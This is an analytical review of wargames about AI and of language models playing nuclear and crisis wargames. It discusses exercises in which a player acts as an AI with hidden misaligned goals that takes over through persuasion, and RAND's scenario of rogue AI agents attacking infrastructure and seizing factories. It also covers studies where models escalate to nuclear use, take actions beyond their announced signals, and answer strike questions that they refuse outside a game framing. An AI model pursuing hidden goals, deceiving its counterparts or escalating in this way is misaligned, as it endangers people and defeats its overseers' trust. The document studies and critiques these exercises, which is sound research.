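Some evidence suggests that role-play helps with prediction. Avin and colleagues cite experiments in which people who acted out a real conflict predicted the decisions made in it much better than people who only tried to imagine themselves in another's position. But those experiments reproduced actual disputes, while the designer of an AI game has to guess what the technology will do, how fast it will arrive and which organisations will matter.

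The game's designers made AI advance faster than their own median forecasts because they wanted players to consider that progress might be quicker than they expected. The faster pace also kept the scenario's politics familiar. Avin and colleagues said that they disclosed this bias in every debrief. By 2024 this faster timetable had proved more accurate than the designers' forecasts. That supports the game's technology tree, but not the players' decisions. The game was less accurate about who would lead, since it gave the main roles to giants such as Alphabet, while start-ups built much of the best AI.

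Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They note that they designed the game, ran it and wrote the paper themselves, shared lessons along the way, and are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation. They would like other teams to build rival games and compare results. They describe Intelligence Rising as a tabletop exercise designed mainly for teaching. CSER's first stated aim for it is to make radically transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible", and a game can do this well without being a fair test of what governments would do.

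It is still unclear whether the game teaches well. The facilitators had the impression that players could change their beliefs a great deal. CSER says it surveys players before and after the game, and promised to publish the results "shortly". In 2025 Gruetzemacher and colleagues described an evaluation based on surveys and interviews as still under way, and no results appear to be public as of December 2026. Without them, nobody outside the project can tell whether players get better at thinking about AI policy or simply move closer to the designers' opinions. The format is spreading anyway. The charity that now runs the game has presented another, about AI in science, with Google DeepMind and a British government research agency, according to SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge*.

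### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit that forecasts the development of AI. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and quickly becomes far more capable than people. The group's *About Us* page says more than a dozen tabletop exercises, with hundreds of people, informed the scenario. The group has run over 30 exercises in all. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists.

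The exercise takes four hours and suits 8 to 14 people. It opens in the scenario's April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human, and China has stolen a copy. The organisers start there because it is the last point in their story that feels to them "anywhere close to a robust prediction". After that, they expect governments to consider extreme moves, and they want to see which ones the players choose.

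The players represent the American and Chinese governments, the leading AI companies, Europe and the AI safety community, and one person plays the AI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who played the AI, explains in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* that each half-hour round stood for a few months, during which his AI grew more capable. He began by rolling dice to determine the AI's goals. These can be goals its makers would want, goals they would not, or a mixture of the two, so the company in the game may not know which goals its AI has.

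Having someone play the AI makes this much more of a wargame than a discussion of AI risk would be, because that player has separate aims and can exploit the other players' quarrels. But Adler notes that his plans were probably worse than a real superintelligence's would be. The organisers have to compensate when they decide what the AI can do, and they may make it too strong in some respects. One player who had seen AIs take over in the game largely through persuasion doubted that real ones would be as persuasive.

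Most runs end with superintelligence, and all of them include cyberattacks. Some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few have reached a third world war. It is hard to infer from these outcomes how likely such events are. A game that opens with a theft of AI software and a close race already gives players most of the reasons for a cyberattack. The share of games in which the AI turns on its makers depends partly on how many bad goals the organisers put into the distribution. Early exercises also helped to shape *AI 2027*, and the exercise now starts from a point within it, so later runs cannot confirm the story up to that point.

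Two runs show how much the starting assumptions about governments can affect the outcome. In one, the American leadership was more competent and more worried about AI than the organisers expect. It led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, the Chinese government was competent and worried but also refused to accept American dominance, and the remaining human players behaved as the organisers expected. The AIs won that run easily.

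A player in both runs gave a plausible explanation. Without a deal, the United States could expect to win the race, at some risk of losing control of its AI, so China would accept almost any American offer that gave it a share of the future. In the run where China made a counterproposal, even Brazil would not back it, for fear of opposing Washington. In the other run, China had fewer chips and allies than the United States, and nothing to offer an American government that didn't want to stop. The game also began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left little time for diplomacy. One organiser thought China could have played more boldly.

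Two runs cannot establish that the change of government caused the change of outcome, because the AI's goals and the players' choices also vary from game to game. Readers can still check the argument about bargaining power against the real distribution of chips and alliances. The first run resembled the plan in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a later scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The group calls this a recommendation, not a prediction. The easy victory in that run suggests that the plan might work if Washington were unusually cautious and capable, but the organisers assumed that it would be.

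### RAND's Robot Insurgency

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises begin later, after something has already gone wrong. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task about as well as a person. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which RAND held over two months starting in the spring of 2025. Each run lasted two hours and needed no preparation. Participants played the senior officials who advise the American president on national security, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

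In the first of two turns, a huge cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. Participants decide whom to blame, how to respond and how to prevent another attack. A week later in the story, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out. The agents have spread around the world and begun to seize factories. Their motives are unknown, and they don't communicate.

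Fifty people took part in the four runs. Seven were current or former senior officials, ten were current or former government staff, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group consisted entirely of people with government experience, while another had nine junior analysts among its twelve members.

All four groups spent much of the first turn discussing who was behind the attack, which the scenario did not reveal. If it was China, participants saw an act of war and wanted to prepare for a move against Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they would have to work with China at once to lock down networks. A government could not easily do all of this at the same time, and a wrong guess in the first week could ruin its chances in the second. The groups therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever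 was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

The groups also listed many things they wished they had. Every group wanted a way to shut down selected machines without shutting down the whole economy, backups for essential services, and a channel to Beijing for discussing a rogue AI. Ideas for fighting back ranged from cutting off a single data centre to setting off electromagnetic pulse weapons. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and could not agree on whether civilians should smash suspect machines.

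Nobody played the rogue AI in RAND's exercise, and the second turn was written in advance, so the groups' plans met no resistance. In that turn, all four groups proposed responses that depended on close coordination with companies and foreign governments, but only one pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and data networks they would need. An opposing player could have cut those networks, and the other three groups would have discovered the problem during play. The exercise is a good way to collect requests from people who know how government works, but not to find out which requests would help.

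Smith and colleagues call their report an initial view. They changed the scenario slightly between the four runs to sharpen the discussion, so the runs were not exact repeats. RAND paid for the work partly with gifts from donors, including prominent funders of AI safety research, and says that donors have no influence over its findings. In future runs, it may give participants some of the capabilities that earlier participants asked for, such as a quick way to trace an attack, and see whether these make a difference, which would be a better test of their value than asking another group what it wants.

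### Rehearsals inside the AI companies

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that leading executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other firms, some of which appear in these scenarios, were privately working through what would follow a catastrophe caused by AI. They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack, which might cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. This is close to the first turn of RAND's game, but the companies are concentrating on the political reaction. Their planners assume that Democrats would gain power in the midterm elections and move quickly to shut AI down. Much of the work is educating members of Congress now, so that the companies can influence the laws politicians propose afterwards.

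Curi also wrote that many leading researchers and executives regard a major incident as inevitable, and that many people in the industry expect one within six to twelve months. OpenAI confirmed that its teams hold exercises to discuss a range of possible scenarios, but said that these "are not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment. OpenAI's statement is consistent with Curi's report, because employees may expect an incident that their company rehearses only as a possibility. The rehearsals are not evidence that a disaster will happen, but they could expose a weak plan, provided that someone argues the case of an angry public or a hostile Congress. A company that sponsors, designs and plays its own game has little reason to make those arguments strong.

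## Wargames as experiments, with people and with language models

Wargame designers disagree about what a single game is worth. Peter Perla, an American naval analyst who wrote a standard guide to the subject, thinks a game's value lies in its effect on the players, who make decisions and are responsible for the results instead of following someone else's story. *Why Wargaming Works* (2011), which he wrote with Ed McGrady, argues that this is why people take a game to heart when they would forget a briefing. If so, one good game may be well worth running. But a vivid game can teach a false lesson as firmly as a true one, and players can't tell from the experience alone whether what they learned is true.

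The political scientists Andrew Reddie and Jacquelyn Schneider want wargames that can also support general claims. They favour analytic wargames, which a designer sets up like laboratory experiments. The designer states a hypothesis, changes one condition between versions of the game, and has many groups play each version.

In 2015 Robert Work, the US deputy defense secretary, and General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pushed the Pentagon to run more and better games. Work worried that the department had let its skill at testing plans decline. The department set up a shared library of game reports and a fund to pay for new games. The library made it easier to find out what other people had played, but when every game covers a different subject, each question still has a sample of one.

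### How little one game proves

Suppose that some outcome, such as a nuclear strike, has probability p each time people play a certain game. The chance that n independent games all pass without it is (1 − p)^n. A designer who has never seen the outcome can rule out, at 95% confidence, only the values of p that would make such a run less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives the largest value that survives:

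p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After one game without a nuclear strike, the probability of a strike in any one game could still be as high as 95%, at the 95% confidence level. That upper limit falls to 63% after three games without a strike and to 7% after 43, the number of games behind the Intelligence Rising findings. These limits assume that the games are independent, but the same three facilitators ran all 43 Intelligence Rising games. Getting the limit below 1% would take 299 games without a strike, too many to staff with generals.

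The formula also accounts only for random variation between runs. It puts a bound on how often something happens in that game, with that scenario and that sort of player. Repeating an unrealistic game 299 times gives a precise estimate for that game, but doesn't show how often the same thing would happen in reality.

### Repeated games with people

Comparing versions of a game avoids some of these problems. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on the International Crisis War Game, in which 580 players worked in small groups, each acting as the cabinet of an invented nuclear-armed country in a crisis with another. In the game's four versions, the cabinet had a secret way to hack the enemy's nuclear command system, a known weakness in its own system, both, or neither.

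Cabinets with a weakness in their command system did not rush to use nuclear weapons. This gave little support to many strategists' fear that a country unsure of its command system would fire its missiles before it lost the use of them. Some of these cabinets did want to hand launch authority to lower commanders or automate it, which brings its own risk of accidents. The groups with the hack were more worrying, because they trusted it too much and were readier to attack the enemy's nuclear forces.

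The invented crisis may have made everybody too calm or too warlike, but it would have done so in all four versions, so the difference between versions is better evidence than the number of nuclear launches. Even that difference comes from people who knew the missiles weren't real. The effective sample is also smaller than 580 because each group made its decisions together.

Lamparth and colleagues (2024) used a similar method to study AI-enabled weapons with 214 national security experts. Teams of these experts advised the American president during a confrontation with China in the Taiwan Strait. In the first of two moves, they recommended a response and set the rules for using a new weapon that could pick targets, or fire, by itself. Teams were told different things about the weapon's accuracy and its crew's training. In the second move, they learned that the president had set the weapon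 to fully automatic and it had misfired, killing Chinese personnel. They then chose among options ranging from diplomacy to invasion.

Every team got the misfire, including any that had advised against automatic fire. The designers needed this because teams facing different second moves would have been hard to compare. But it meant that the players' first decision had no effect on what happened next, much as in a scripted tabletop exercise. It also removed what Perla values most, which is that players have to live with the consequences of their decisions. Designers who want experimental control usually have to give up some of those consequences.

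Lamparth and colleagues then gave the same material to language models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation. The models' responses were broadly similar to the experts' in general level but differed on particular actions, and could be more aggressive. When a model wrote out a discussion among imaginary team members, the members agreed with one another far too readily. Describing them as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the decisions, which makes such a model a poor substitute for a human team, whatever its average answer.

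### The first escalation studies

A language model can play 299 games in a few days, and researchers soon had models playing every side. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and an unfinished version of GPT-4, all long superseded. In each game, one model played all eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions. Every model escalated, sometimes suddenly. The worst was the unfinished GPT-4, which had not had the usual training on human ratings of its answers.

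Schneider, who worked on that study, told Politico that "the AI is always playing Curtis LeMay", the Air Force general from the SIGMA games. According to The Decoder, her team suspects this behavior comes from the training data, because people write much more about wars than about crises that never became wars.

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reran the neutral scenario from the 2024 study with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. The average escalation score was 6.37. Lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, cut the score by 48%. Asking each country to write private thoughts about de-escalation before it acted cut it by 57%. A 50-word summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8%.

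Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, which is a strong conclusion to draw from one small model and ten runs per condition. Nuclear actions fell to zero with the de-escalation prompt, but by the formula above, ten runs without a nuclear action are compatible with one occurring in as many as 26% of games. They also did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their aims. Their result does show that a sentence or two in the prompt can halve the score, so the original score depended on the prompt as well as the model.

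### Payne's nuclear tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran the most detailed of these experiments, using three models from 2025: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games, totalling 329 turns, as the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention (the signal), and separately chose an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at once. The actions came from a ladder of 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored the options from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only the descriptions, not the scores. A small share of nuclear-level moves, selected at random, came out one to three rungs higher than the model had chosen, and the opponent could not tell that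 this was an accident.

Comparing the models' signals with their actions showed how they used their reputations. At low levels of escalation, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time. In the middle range of the ladder, from a demonstration explosion to a limited nuclear strike, its actions went further than its signals 70% of the time. Gemini matched its signals only half the time overall and could exceed them at any level, and opponents trusted it less.

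In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use, a score of 450 or more. Two of the rungs above 450 are threats to attack cities, so the share of games with an actual strike could be a little lower. Three games reached all-out nuclear war, two by accident and one because Gemini chose it deliberately. In more than 600 choices, no model picked any of the eight concessions on the ladder.

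GPT-5.2 changed the most when games had a deadline. Without one, the median of its highest score per game was 175, the rung for moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. With one, the median was 900, and its win rate rose from zero to 75%. The 900 is the midpoint between two kinds of threat, at 850 and 950, and isn't itself a rung on the ladder. The scores only rank the rungs, so the rise from 175 to 900 doesn't mean that GPT-5.2 became five times as aggressive.

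It is also unclear whether the deadline caused the change. Payne used three scenarios without deadlines and four with them, and no scenario appeared in both forms. In one deadline scenario, each leader read that the enemy was about to launch and that "success requires decisive nuclear action". In another, each leader read that the enemy meant to overthrow the government and that every option had to be considered. Such language might well lead a model to escalate even without a deadline. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the two effects, but thinks the models behaved consistently enough across scenarios to point to the deadline. Running each scenario with and without a deadline would separate them.

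The rules favoured escalation too. After each turn, the side that had chosen the higher rung gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. A threat to destroy cities counted for no more than a lesser nuclear threat until someone had used a nuclear weapon. Payne meant this rule to mark the importance of first use, but it also gave players a reason to use a nuclear weapon, so that their threats would count in full. Conceding usually meant losing territory, so the models' refusal to concede is much less surprising than it would be in a game where both sides could gain from a settlement.

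### Whether escalation comes from the model or the game

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a very different result. The two analysts at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had AI players run two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute. The players, who set their own goals and wrote their moves freely, staged some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. They again avoided war after League and Dawson gave one country, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons. Finally, the analysts told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and that, they write, got "nukes flying".

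League and Dawson suspect that the objective matters more than the model, but they acknowledge that a few runs of each version can't show this. They don't name the model they used. Their game also differed from Payne's by allowing free moves instead of offering a menu, and they don't know which difference mattered.

Other experiments partly support them. Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, ran 3,604 games about American pressure on Denmark over Greenland, with eight recent models including DeepSeek V3.2. All eight escalated more when the prompt presented an American takeover as a real possibility. In the English-language games, stressing international law and Greenland's right to decide its own future brought escalation almost back to its original level.

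The best evidence that the model also matters comes from Payne's own games. In his scenario about keeping allies, GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. Claude and Gemini, under the same scenario and rules, were threatening cities within 16 turns. These are single games, but the rules alone seem unlikely to explain the difference. Most likely the models differ in how readily they escalate when a game rewards it.

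To find out, League and Dawson propose running one scenario on one fixed version of one model, with all four combinations of free or menu moves and self-chosen or assigned goals. They think a few hundred runs would be enough. If assigned goals raise escalation under both kinds of move, the earlier studies were largely measuring the effect of their own instructions. The experiment should then be repeated on other models, because a thousand runs of one model can't reveal a bias present in every run. It would also be worth adding a version of the scoring in which both sides lose territory by using nuclear weapons, which neither side of this argument has tried.

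Researchers are already isolating single causes in this way. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) adds one framing sentence to an otherwise identical scenario, shuffles the order of the answers and repeats each run. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gives nine models the same history of a crisis up to its tenth round and asks for one decision, changing only the language of the prompt. The drawback, which Lamparth and colleagues' work shares, is that a model given nine rounds of somebody else's decisions is answering a question more than playing a game.

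In the second experiment, several of the nine models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine answered when the same decision was a move in an academic game. A model's play may therefore be a poor guide to the advice it would give an official in a real crisis. A person's play may be a poor guide for much the same reason.

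### Models compared with human players

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with groups of American business students who had played countries and organisations in four simulations, about the Arctic, Taiwan, the Middle East and a wildfire. The researchers gave the same briefings and options to Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Mistral 3 and Qwen 3.5-Plus. The models made the same choice as the students between 25% and 54% of the time in the first round, and between 16% and 33% in the second. Both students and models chose more severe actions as the games went on, and the increase was largest for Gemini and Claude.

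Each choice had between three and six options, so a player choosing at random would match the students 17% to 33% of the time. By the second round, the models were doing about as well as chance. The match rate fell partly because the wildfire simulation, where models and students agreed most, lasted only one round and so was not included in the second-round figures. The number of choices, 63 and then 45, also suggests that only about one group of students played each role. Nobody knows how often a second group would have agreed with the first, so a 54% match could be poor or excellent.

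Reddie and Ankit Panda argue in War on the Rocks that treating games between models as wargames is a "category error", because wargaming is a way to study how people think. They say such games can teach researchers about the models but very little about a nuclear war that humans would control. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that a model would capture how strange people are, even if it copied their decisions well. League and Dawson reply that people and AI systems may make future decisions together, in which case a game without the AI leaves out one of the decision-makers.

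Both positions can be right, since they concern different questions. League and Dawson themselves report some damaging evidence against using AI players to answer the older question, what people would do. In a set of Napoleonic games, their AI player for France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. It seemed to be repeating the historical record. A player that does this is least useful in games about crises that haven't happened yet, which are the games planners want.

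### Models as umpires

Some seminars at the US Army War College used language models in the 2026 academic year to speed up adjudication, according to War Room (2026), the college's online journal. This revives the Prussian argument over whether umpires should follow fixed rules or use their own judgment, but an experimenter can now ask an AI umpire to judge the same move twice.

Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, had Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro umpire the same 378 actions more than once. The actions came from nine games of a matrix-style exercise about AI agents that broke into another company's servers. The players followed a script and the dice rolls stayed fixed, so only the umpire's ruling could change a result. A second run changed 3% to 6% of the outcomes when the umpires started from a rulebook number they could adjust, and 14% to 16% when they set the odds freely. Replacing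 one model with the other when the odds were set freely added only about three percentage points, and nine games are too few to be sure of a gap that small.

A panel of four AI umpires reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but most of the reversals cancelled out, so the total number of successes changed by only eight. One of the exercise's published findings rested on 15 rulings, and how often it appeared depended on the umpire. Epstein did not test which rulings were correct, and an umpire that followed a bad rulebook would be very consistent but often wrong.

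Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, argues that nobody should use a game with language models to inform plans, doctrine, policy or a crisis response unless it has an auditable safety case. This is a documented argument, with evidence that an outsider can check, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In an open-ended game, language models may determine both what a country attempts and what happens as a result. Matlin lists five ways this can go wrong:

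- decision laundering, which lets a choice pass as the finding of a game;
- adjudication opacity, when nobody can see why the umpire ruled as it did;
- role collapse, when a model stops playing the part it was given;
- escalation through adjudication, when the umpire's rulings drive the conflict upwards;
- failure of strategic imagination.

None of these problems is unique to machines. Millennium Challenge lent false support to a decision about doctrine, and RAND's staff struggled to stay in character as the Soviet government. No human wargame has had to produce a safety case, and League and Dawson think it fair to compare AI players with human ones instead of with perfection. Matlin's rule would be too strict for a classroom, or for a planner who only wants ideas to check by other means. It is easier to defend where an official might act on the result, because a thousand runs look like strong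 evidence even when the same model has played both sides and judged every move. For now, Matlin would use open-ended wargames to stress-test the AI systems that might advise such officials, but would not count a good performance in one as a safety case.
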